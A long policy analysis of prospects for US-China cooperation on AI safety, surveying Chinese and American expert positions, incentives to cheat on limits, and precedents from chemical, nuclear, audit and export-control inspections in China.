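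CISS and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held a quieter, unofficial dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019, and it has involved more of the foreign policy experts. According to CISS, the two sides had met 14 times by June 2026, and each had published three reports on terminology. Liu's common language could therefore build on these reports. But the experts, who cannot commit their governments, took almost seven years to get this far, and officials would have to negotiate definitions that had real consequences.

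### How far these views represent China

Three of the five experts work at the same centre. Xiao, Sun and Dong all contributed to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a CISS report that drew on the talks with Brookings. Their agreement that the two countries should cooperate shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence. It is also unsurprising, because people who join dialogues with Americans tend to favour cooperation already.

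Xiao has written that many experts on both sides share similar concerns about where AI is heading, according to CISS. This is her personal impression, formed mostly among people who chose to attend joint expert meetings. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the published views of only three prominent scientists, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, so it can't show how common their views are.

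A survey would be better evidence, provided readers knew who had been asked and the question was concrete. Many experts might agree that "AI safety requires international verification", but far fewer might agree that a Chinese company should install a device partly designed in California. The second proposal matters more here, and it would be worth asking data-centre engineers about it as well as professors.

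Some of those engineers are angry with American AI companies. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared the danger to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Comments from Chinese readers were overwhelmingly supportive, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. The response to one viral post doesn't show how common these views are, but a verification scheme would need the cooperation of people like Liu, and they may be much more suspicious than the scholars who go to Venice.

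Western readers also see only a selection of what Chinese experts write. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects encouraging statements by Chinese leaders and diplomats. The institute campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it has an interest in showing that China might agree to one. Even if all the quotations are genuine, they could give too hopeful a picture, and an opponent of talks could compile an equally accurate collection of hostile statements.

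Chinese experts also have to consider what they are allowed to say. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent work on AI safety in China has almost no funding, so experts have few places to work outside universities and state-backed institutes. Chinese law also puts charities under the Communist Party's leadership. In the proposals described here, the experts freely criticise American export controls and standards, but the only clear criticism of Beijing is Xiao's remark about the missing agenda. A scholar who thought China should open its data centres without asking for anything in return would have good reason not to publish the idea.

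The range of permitted opinion can change quickly. Kyle Chan of Brookings wrote in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese leaders worry more about AI's political and social effects than about a threat to human survival. In mid-November, however, an article in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, and that it doesn't call for slower development. Even so, the article should make it safer for other Chinese authors to raise the subject.

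In September the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, described AI as a direct threat to China's political and ideological security, as *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* (Sacks, 2026) recounts. Liu Chong's affiliation with the ministry's think tank could therefore mean two things. The ministry may be using the think tank to test a serious proposal, or it may simply allow researchers to discuss risks in general while its own officers would resist any foreign device in a data centre. Liu's article isn't enough to tell which, but the ministry would accept his insistence on keeping technology secret in either case.

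Finally, many of these proposals are written for foreign readers. Dong's article is in English, and Xiao wrote hers for an American magazine. Writers who want to encourage the dialogue will naturally stress what Americans might accept. But CISS also posted a Chinese translation of Xiao's article, including her argument for continued dialogue, so she wasn't hiding her views from Chinese readers.

In *超越二元论*, published in a Chinese academic journal, Qi Haotian of Peking University (2025) sorts countries' relations over AI by how serious a risk is and how easily they can identify it. Cooperation is only one of his four outcomes, alongside regulation, competitive confrontation and cautious isolation. He argues that when countries judge the same risk differently, they also differ in how willing they are to cooperate and how many precautions they take. Inspectors could help resolve disagreements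 about facts, such as what a model can do, but they would be much less useful if Washington and Beijing agreed on the facts and still disagreed about how much danger to accept.

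## How outside analysts read China's aims

Most American analysts accept that Beijing wants American technology. They disagree about whether it also fears AI, and so about whether Washington should pressure China, swap information with it, or offer it a deal. They mostly rely on the same few facts, several of which fit more than one motive.

### What happened in Geneva

Chris McGuire led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he concludes from the Geneva talks of May 2024 that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Seth Center, who led the State Department's side in Geneva, similarly said in WVIA's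 *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese were courteous but had decided to "play for geopolitical advantage".

McGuire leaves out the technical agencies in the Chinese team. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists them alongside the foreign ministry. But the technical agencies were there in support, so he may still be right about who did most of the talking.

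The Geneva talks may also have failed for bureaucratic reasons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither government has an institution that combines the skill to test AI models with authority over national security, industrial policy and diplomacy. Without support from such an institution, a Chinese diplomat would probably fall back on the usual complaints about export controls, whatever China's leaders thought about AI accidents. The talks are therefore fairly weak evidence of China's motives. The evidence would be stronger if China sent the people who test its models to a later round and they also talked mostly about chips.

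Center thinks that since 2024 more Chinese researchers have come to take the risks of AI seriously, China's leaders have discussed them a little more openly, and several capable Chinese models have given Beijing more confidence. But he also thinks Beijing may see an opportunity to let Americans agonise over the safety of their models while Chinese companies sell theirs around the world.

### Would a larger American lead make China cooperate?

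McGuire believes China worries more about falling further behind the United States than about criminals or terrorists misusing a model. In the spring of 2026 he put the gap at eight months, and he thinks China won't accept a serious limit while it believes it can catch up. He therefore wants Washington to close every loophole in its chip controls and extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. He expects that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want a deal that put even modest limits on it, and would keep its own promises because it would expect Washington to catch any cheating and retaliate.

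McGuire cites China's long refusal to negotiate over nuclear weapons as evidence of bad faith. That refusal is a problem for this plan, because China's stated reason was its much smaller arsenal. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, thinks the same may happen with AI. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, he writes that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity because it doesn't want to negotiate from behind. McGuire could answer that a small nuclear force can still deter an attack, while a country two years behind in AI might have no comparable protection. McGuire may be right, but a frightened government could also build faster and hide more.

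He says that any agreement with China today would be impossible to verify, but that China would keep a later one for fear that superior American models would detect violations. He also doesn't explain how a better model would reveal what was happening inside a Chinese data centre. It might help American spies break into the centre's network, but Beijing would be very unlikely to agree to that as a method of inspection.

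Washington can threaten new export controls only if it hasn't already imposed them. If it closed every loophole before the talks, it would need some other penalty for cheating. It could promise to relax the controls in return for good behaviour, but McGuire wants to keep them out of the dialogue altogether.

The November rule on chip rentals was a small part of what he wants, and Xi still raised AI safety in Shenzhen three days later. Nothing in the Chinese account of the meeting looks like a concession to pressure, though three days was too short to expect one. American pressure also fell short of "maximum". Trump suggested that week that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

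Anthropic has made a different case for tighter controls. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, the company argues that if Chinese models catch up, developers in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less. This could be true even if China's leaders were sincerely worried about safety, so the argument doesn't depend on knowing their aims. Anthropic would also benefit from weaker Chinese competitors.

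A large lead may matter more for American willingness to talk. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump is freer to approve talks because he is confident of being ahead. Chan still thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

McGuire predicted that nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one", the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. The Shenzhen meeting seems to contradict this, because the understanding that Bessent described afterwards also covers other major military actions. But it would be a weak counterexample even if both governments confirmed it in writing. A general could let AI choose every target and still approve the attack himself, so neither military would have to give up much.

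### Is it safe to sign anything?

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, supports talks between the two governments but opposes any binding commitment. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* bases this position on two earlier treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships, and the other powers had planned their navies around the limits for years by the time Japan left the treaty system in the 1930s. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

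This argument assumes only that Beijing would cheat if cheating were easy and hard to detect. Evidence that Xi sincerely fears AI would do little to weaken it, since Soviet leaders had good reason to fear disease and still violated the ban on biological weapons.

But the two treaties failed for different reasons, and neither failure shows that inspections don't work. The biological weapons convention had no inspection system, so its failure is a better argument for verification than against agreements. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which bound it until the end of 1936, so its rivals had two years' warning. Two years is a long time in AI, so an AI agreement would probably need a shorter notice period and a ban on preparing large training runs during that period.

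R Street also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's parameter count is a poor measure of what it can do. That is a good objection to a limit on parameters. A limit on the number of operations used in training is closer to tonnage, since inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run. The limit would still need regular revision. If developers halved the computing power needed for the same performance each year, then after three years a model trained with 10²⁷ operations would be as capable as one that had once needed 8 × 10²⁷.

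David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, shares R Street's pessimism. In Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he contrasted AI with Cold War nuclear weapons, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". But Washington and Moscow couldn't verify everything either. Their 1963 test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they thought they could check, and left out underground tests, which were harder to distinguish from earthquakes at a distance. An AI agreement could similarly cover very large training runs and leave out smaller research projects.

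R Street likes crisis hotlines because they don't restrict anyone, but they can fail. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Kimmel recalls, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line meant for such crises, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, worries about how China would respond to a serious AI accident. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* summarises her view that China's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would close itself off and not share what had happened. If so, the incident channel would be least useful for accidents inside China.

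### Testing without a bargain

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander think McGuire and R Street are worrying about the wrong kind of meeting. In the Brookings article *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that technical officials meet regularly to share ways of testing models and making them safer. The two countries would not trade concessions, and the officials would not discuss export controls or Chinese access to American models.

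In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would take precautions because it thinks they are sensible, whatever the other does. China would not be promising anything, so Washington would have nothing to verify.

MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example of this approach. Biden and Xi negotiated when and how to announce it, but neither agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons only because the other would. As the example also shows, the approach can produce only restraint that each government already wanted, so it gives a Chinese developer that would like to train a larger model no reason to stop.

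Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, would start with tests for the most extreme risks, such as models that help someone build a biological weapon. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) rejects trading chips for safety promises. Singer sees reason for optimism because China has started the technical work. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's.

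Only five of China's ten leading AI developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). But monthly output of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, which suggests that Chinese scientists are taking the subject more seriously.

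Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* noted that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuses requests to make biological weapons less reliably than American models do. McGuire's supporters might see this as indifference to safety and argue that talks are pointless. Singer could reply that talks are urgent because better tests would help Chinese developers fix the problem.

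Sharing tests has its own risks. A good test for biological weapons contains knowledge about making them, and a description of how a tester got past a model's safeguards can help an attacker do the same. Singer would therefore exclude sensitive biological knowledge and methods for getting models to disclose secrets. The two sides could still compare how they organise tests and what they count as a failure.

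American officials may also learn about China's progress and weaknesses from the meetings, and former US officials quoted by Chow consider this a reason to hold them. This argument is a good reply to Americans who think talks benefit only Beijing, but Chinese officials can also read it and may respond by sending people who know less.

Kimmel asked two groups to rate 12 topics for their value and for the chance that governments could make progress on them. One group had taken part in official US-China talks under Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other was involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every topic, perhaps because its members had spent more time with Chinese scientists and less time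 negotiating with Chinese officials.

### Would Beijing agree to slow down?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, wanted the September dialogue to go further and discuss slowing AI development. According to its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The party probably believes it can control Chinese developers and worries more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model.

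If this is right, Beijing would have a strong interest in slowing American companies but less interest in slowing its own. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). This reaction seems at first to count against the claim that Beijing has a strong interest in slowing American companies.

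But Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China rejected a slowdown that came with measures to hold it back, which doesn't show how it would respond to one without them. This fits Schaefer's view that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

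Before the September talks, a post from China's state broadcaster set two conditions for discussing AI. The sides should distinguish real security threats from mere competition, and Washington should first show that its rules effectively constrained American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition, partly because it had already restricted the release of American models. Beijing might disagree, because Washington restricted Anthropic's models through an order against foreign access, which from China looks more like exclusion than self-restraint. Washington has also kept its wider framework for reviewing models secret, so Chinese officials can't check how strict it is.

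The think tank proposed five results for September. The governments did announce a channel for urgent warnings and, as Berkowitz reported, another meeting by November. Their published texts did not define a "genuine security threat" or commit either country to sharing research on controlling AI, and neither text mentioned slowing AI development. China seems willing to accept the easier parts of the plan, but Washington may have been just as reluctant to accept the rest. Bessent had said two weeks earlier that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

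The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants much stricter limits and has drafted a treaty to impose them. Its collection of Chinese statements includes a 2023 speech in which China's UN ambassador said humanity must be able to "press the stop button", and a 2025 warning by Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang about reckless competition among countries. These statements are evidence against the view that Beijing invented its concern in 2026 to get chips, but they are less useful for predicting whether it would sign a treaty, because China does not offer in any of the official statements to limit a Chinese developer or admit a foreign inspector.

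Translation is another problem. In July, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable", which an American might take to mean AI that obeys its operators. Kimmel points out that Chinese officials may use such words for technology that is safe from foreign interference. Xi probably meant both, since he also spoke in July of preventing "loss of control", but a treaty would have to specify which meaning applies.

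Future events could count against each of these positions:

| Position | What it assumes about Beijing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | It wants to catch up and uses talks to get technology | China accepts a verifiable limit while close behind, without getting looser controls |
| R Street Institute | It would cheat if cheating were cheap | Inspectors in a realistic trial reliably find a hidden training run |
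| MacCarthy and Schonander | It will share methods if nobody demands concessions | Chinese delegates keep raising chips after both sides have ruled out bargaining |
| Singer | It now accepts that extreme risks are real | Chinese tests find a dangerous capability and regulators ignore them |
| Center for American Progress | It fears that an uncontrolled AI system would threaten party rule | Washington offers a mutual slowdown without new chip controls, and Beijing won't discuss it |
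| MIRI | Its leaders mean their warnings and might accept strict limits | Beijing rejects an equal limit even with inspections it helped to design |

### Why Chinese developers give their models away

Almost all leading Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download the weights and run or change the model. American critics see this as reckless, because a developer can't recall a dangerous model or stop users from removing its safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander see openness as a commercial strategy to build Chinese AI into products around the world. Schaefer thinks openness has also become a geopolitical position. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, now derive from Chinese originals.

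These explanations are compatible, and none of them shows that Beijing is indifferent to accidents. Companies may have chosen open release when their models were too weak to do much damage. China's approach to more dangerous models will be a better test of its concern. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, partly for fear that the United States will use them to attack Chinese networks. If it does, it will have given up some foreign influence for security, though to guard against American hackers rather than a runaway model.

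Closing the models would make some checks harder. An American laboratory can download and test an open Chinese model without asking anyone. It would need the developer's permission to test a closed one, and would have to trust that the developer had supplied the version customers use.

MacCarthy and Schonander warn Washington not to use safety talks to push China away from open models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to weaken its companies. In his own article, MacCarthy suggests that the United States require foreign open models to pass American safety tests before sites such as Hugging Face can host them, and that it apply the tests to American models as well. Beijing might still see this requirement as an attempt to weaken its companies, particularly if only Americans wrote the tests.

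### Wanting chips and fearing accidents

A government can want more powerful AI and still fear it. In a single essay in September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, both accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold others back and warned that AI could expose China's critical infrastructure to attack.

Fear can be a reason to want the technology. Access to Anthropic's Mythos model would help China defend its own networks as well as attack those of others. MacCarthy and Schonander report that a Chinese think tank asked for access and Amodei refused. McGuire could see that request as an attempt to use safety concerns to gain technology, while a Chinese network engineer could see it as ordinary prudence, and both might be right.

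What matters for an agreement is which accidents Beijing fears. Suppose a government would gain *g* by secretly breaking a limit, but would also run an extra risk *r* of an accident in its own laboratories. If inspectors catch it with probability *p*, it loses *L*, which includes the other side's compliance. Cheating doesn't pay if:

*p* > (*g* − *r*) / *L*

Suppose the gain from cheating, *g*, is 10 and the loss from being caught, *L*, is 40, in arbitrary units. A government with no fear of its own models will cheat unless inspectors have more than a 25% chance of catching it. If it counts the risk of an accident as a loss of 6, a 10% chance is enough. Inspections can therefore be weaker when a government really fears its own models, but they are still necessary.

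If the Center for American Progress is right, however, Beijing mainly fears American accidents. That would leave *r* close to zero but increase *L*, because China would lose more if the United States abandoned the limit in response to cheating. With *L* at 80 and *r* at zero, inspectors would need a 12.5% chance of catching a violation. An agreement that restrained only China would lack this advantage, since Beijing would have no American restraint to protect.

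A promise of future chip deliveries would also give China more to lose by cheating, although each delivery would increase what it could gain. McGuire, Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep chips out of the safety talks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute has asked how cooperation on advanced AI would look to Beijing if Washington kept restricting China's computing power. Shared testing would still be fairly easy for Beijing to accept, because China would get useful methods and give up little. A limit on training would have to offer China something more, most obviously an equal limit on American companies.

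Some measures are worth taking even if the other side is insincere. The Center for American Progress suggests that the United States publish research on how to keep AI under control. It argues that the United States might benefit even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their models safer. Another such measure is to warn Beijing about software flaws, but only once a fix is ready. Chinese engineers can then check that the fix works, and China's intelligence services get no early chance to exploit the flaw.

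For provisions that need verification, negotiators should avoid rules that depend on motive. In 2015, China and the United States promised not to steal trade secrets online "with the intent of" helping their companies compete. Kimmel calls that pledge unenforceable, since neither government would let the other judge its intentions. An AI agreement that banned training "for hostile purposes" would have the same flaw. Inspectors could much more easily check a rule about how many operations a company may use, or which tests it must run before release, because they would not first have to agree on what Beijing wanted.

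## Inspections China has accepted and refused in other fields

By the end of 2024, international chemical weapons inspectors had made 701 visits to sites in China, more than in any other country. China has also kept inspectors waiting, limited what they could see and refused to let them return. None of these cases involved AI chips, but they are the closest evidence of how Beijing would handle AI inspections.

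### Chemical plants and abandoned weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Many industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons, so member states must declare the plants that make or use them, and the OPCW inspects some of those plants. According to China's State Council Information Office, 508 of the OPCW's 701 inspections in China were at civilian industrial sites.

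The OPCW chooses the plants and the inspectors. A government can reject a particular inspector in advance, but it can't pick the replacement. For most ordinary plants, the government gets five days' notice, and the visit lasts no more than 24 hours. Inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of banned chemicals. They can take samples but seldom do. In 2016 they made eight visits to Chinese plants that handled some of the more dangerous industrial chemicals, and took samples on one of those visits.

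These routine visits are good evidence that Beijing can tolerate foreign inspectors in buildings that hold commercial secrets. But the total number of visits makes China look more open than it is, because China has more declared plants than any other country and would get many visits anyway.

The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection at short notice, at any site in another member's territory. The accused government can hide unrelated secrets but can't turn the inspectors away. No member has ever demanded one, so China's 701 visits don't show how it would react to an accusation. During the negotiations China gave cautious support to a weaker American version, according to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the nuclear test ban talks from the UN's disarmament research institute. The United States had called for inspections "anytime, anywhere" in 1984, but backed away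 after the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1988.

China has been keener on inspections of the chemical weapons that Japanese troops abandoned there in the Second World War. The Chinese delegation to the OPCW (2024) complained that searchers have found about 400,000 in 18 provinces and Japan has destroyed only around a quarter. Inspectors verify the destruction by visiting the sites, using monitoring and recording equipment, and reading documents (OPCW, 2024). The use of recording equipment at a guarded site in China seems only a limited precedent for AI, because Japan is the country with a promise to keep and China wants the inspectors to watch it.

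Inspections of Chinese industry stalled during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2022 the OPCW's director-general blamed China for the delay. The Chinese delegation to the OPCW (2022) rejected the criticism and asked the organisation to respect China's disease controls. Those controls applied to nearly every visitor. But a government could use a quarantine or a visa rule to keep inspectors out of a data centre for three months without refusing an inspection.

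### Nuclear facilities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts material from them to weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers don't have to accept these inspections, but they volunteered some civilian facilities, mainly to show other countries that accepting inspections wouldn't put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. China was the last of the five to volunteer. Its offer in 1985 surprised other delegates, the Los Angeles Times reported in *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. The agreement took effect in September 1989, according to the IAEA.

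China decides which facilities to offer for inspection, and the IAEA chooses from those. In 2018 the facilities under safeguards were a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant, according to the Japanese disarmament project Hiroshima for Peace. The IAEA doesn't publish how often it inspects them. Under agreements of this kind, a country with nuclear weapons can also withdraw material from inspection.

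In 2002 China became the first nuclear power to complete the procedures for an Additional Protocol, according to its Foreign Ministry's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010). An Additional Protocol gives the IAEA more information about a country's nuclear work. In most countries it also gives inspectors "complementary access", which lets them visit places outside the usual inspections at short notice to look for activities the government hasn't declared. Hiroshima for Peace notes that the American, British and French protocols allow such visits, but the Chinese and Russian ones don't provide for them.

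China could therefore be first and still give up very little. Under an AI agreement on the same pattern, it would offer inspectors three data centres of its choice and keep the right to withdraw one. Inspecting them might be useful practice, but it couldn't show that China was keeping to a national limit on training.

### The nuclear test ban

*China and the CTBT Negotiations* describes the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, held from 1994 to 1996, as the first important negotiations on a multilateral disarmament treaty in which China took part from beginning to end. They provide the best record of what Chinese officials say about inspections when they expect to be bound by the result.

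The treaty has two main ways of catching a secret test. A worldwide network of stations monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive material. If the evidence looks suspicious, a member can ask for an inspection of the site. China fought hardest over what evidence could justify such a request, and over how many countries would have to approve it.

Washington wanted to use any information it had, including its own intelligence. China objected that national technical means were "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective", according to UNIDIR. Few countries had good spy satellites, and China said it had already been the victim of false American intelligence. It probably meant the case of the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship that the United States accused in 1993 of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. Sha Zukang, who represented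 China at that inspection, later led its delegation in the test ban talks.

In September 1995 China said it would accept no evidence from national technical means. By June 1996, Sha said they might have a "supplementary role" if the data were technical, reliable, verifiable and lawfully obtained. He still categorically rejected "human intelligence", meaning information from spies and informants, according to the United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996). The final treaty lets members use national technical means in ways consistent with international law, and the negotiators understood this to exclude espionage.

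China had proposed that the treaty's members pay for a shared set of satellites, along with about 60 ground sensors for the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, so it did not object to satellites themselves. Most delegations thought the satellites far too expensive. The proposal fits China's complaint, since every member would have had the same evidence, though China may have made it knowing it would be refused.

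The other big dispute was over how many of the executive council's 51 members must approve an inspection. The United States wanted a simple majority, or 26, and China wanted two thirds, or 34. Sha said that China could not sign without a two-thirds requirement, but they settled on 30. China can therefore block an inspection if 21 other members vote against it or abstain. It would have needed only 17 others under its own proposal and 25 under the American one. China also wanted up to three days of compulsory consultation and up to three weeks of preparation before inspectors set out, but the treaty requires them to arrive within a week of the request.

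China resisted closer monitoring of its test site at Lop Nor. When Russia asked for extra stations near the nuclear powers' test sites, China replied that Lop Nor was already watched more closely than the global average, which included countries that had never tested a bomb. The negotiators got around the objection by moving a planned station in Kazakhstan nearer to the Chinese border, which didn't require China's explicit agreement.

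China signed the treaty in September 1996 but has never ratified it, and neither has the United States. The treaty isn't in force, so nobody has used its inspection procedure. But its monitoring network is running, and China agreed to host 12 of the facilities, according to the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO. The first Chinese station was certified in December 2016, 20 years after China signed. Six had been certified by August 2025, according to the white paper that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted. The Global Times (2025) reported that work on certifying two more began that October.

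The stations are an interesting model for AI because the host country owns and operates them, while the CTBTO certifies them and receives the data. China has also supplied equipment, donating two gas detectors of its own design to a practice inspection in 2014, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. But other countries accept a Chinese operator partly because stations outside China can detect the same explosion. If a Chinese operator misreported what a data centre was doing, stations in other countries would not detect it.

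### Support for inspections that don't exist

The ban on biological weapons has no inspection system, and China says it wants one. In the same white paper, it calls for a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism" and supports a new international agency for biological arms control. China risks very little by saying this, because the United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001 and governments have not agreed on another, so no Chinese laboratory has had to prepare for an inspector. The statement still shows that Chinese officials have no general objection to the word "verification".

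China's views on checking nuclear disarmament are more detailed. China has refused to negotiate over its own arsenal, but in May 2025 it commented to the United Nations on a proposed group of experts on verification. *Positions and views of the Government of China* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) supported research and the use of new technologies, and said the experts should work by consensus and start with the easier tasks.

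China insisted most firmly that verification be tied to a specific treaty. It opposed a universal template, or anything else that would set the rules of later treaties in advance. If Chinese officials applied this position to AI, they could let their scientists study verification devices with foreigners but refuse to endorse a standard device before the two governments had agreed on a limit. That refusal would be awkward, because developing a device that both sides trusted could take years, and a limit would be very hard to check without one.

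### The audit inspections

American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of all companies, including foreign ones, that sell shares in the United States. For years, Chinese authorities wouldn't let it inspect properly. The China Securities Regulatory Commission issued restrictive rules in 2009, and China remained an outlier while most other countries reached agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Chinese officials feared that audit papers, especially those of state-owned companies, might contain state secrets.

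In 2020 Congress passed a law to halt trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies, worth between $1 trillion and $2 trillion, were at risk, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*. In August 2022 China signed a protocol promising full access.

The PCAOB then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect the mainland firm KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They reviewed eight audits, deliberately chosen from the kinds China had previously withheld. They read thousands of pages, interviewed the auditors and took documents away. The PCAOB (2022) reported that the Chinese authorities removed nothing from the papers. The inspectors found serious faults in seven of the eight audits. The PCAOB published the results the next year,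 and China didn't end the arrangement in response.

Chinese officials described the same inspections differently. The Americans said that they had chosen the firms and audits "without consultation with, nor input from" the Chinese authorities. In a statement on the financial news site Mondo Visione, the Chinese regulator said that the two sides had made plans after thorough communication, and that the Americans had received the audit papers through the Chinese regulator. Both accounts could be true if the Americans chose the targets alone and the Chinese delivered the files. Outsiders can't check, because neither government has published the agreement, as the law firm Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* noted.

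According to *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation* (2022), by another law firm, Winston & Strawn, inspectors could view certain "restricted data" only in camera, meaning in a closed setting. This is a modest version of what AI inspectors would need, a way to examine secret material without taking it away. It suits documents better than model weights, because an inspector can't memorise billions of numbers but also can't learn much by reading them.

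The agreement is formally reciprocal. CGTN (2022), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, quoted a Chinese official as saying that regulators from each country could inspect firms in the other. China Justice Observer's *China and US Sign Audit Oversight Cooperation Agreement* also stressed that the terms bound both sides equally. Chinese regulators have little use for the right to inspect American firms, since American companies rarely list on mainland exchanges. But reciprocity let Beijing present the deal as cooperation between equals when it was mainly giving in to an American demand.

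The arrangement was still in place in October 2026, when the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026), so they now work on the mainland as well as in Hong Kong. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that Washington has lately been scrutinising the agreement more closely and that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards.

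### Checks on American exports

The United States also sends officials to Chinese companies to check whether they are using sensitive American goods as promised. The two countries' commerce ministries set out how to arrange these visits in an exchange of letters in April 2004. An American official stationed in Beijing asks for a visit, and the Chinese ministry arranges it and sends people along. The American official checks that the goods are at the right address and are being used for the right purpose.

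The letters didn't settle how quickly a visit had to happen, and American officials complained for years about delays. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that if a foreign government held up a check for 60 days, the company due to be checked would go on a list of buyers that Washington couldn't verify, which makes trade with American suppliers harder. After another 60 days the company could be put on the much stricter Entity List. China soon allowed more visits. The department took about 25 Chinese companies off the unverified list that December and another 27 in August 2023.

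This case is the closest of these to a simple check on AI chips. An inspector who can find a machine tool in Wuhan and read its serial number could do the same for a rack of processors. The visits would not reveal what the processors were doing, and an official who comes once with a Chinese escort can't tell whether the owner moved the chips in the day before. These letters give Beijing no matching right to inspect Chinese exports in American factories, so it has accepted one-sided checks when its companies wanted the goods.

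### The weapons laboratories

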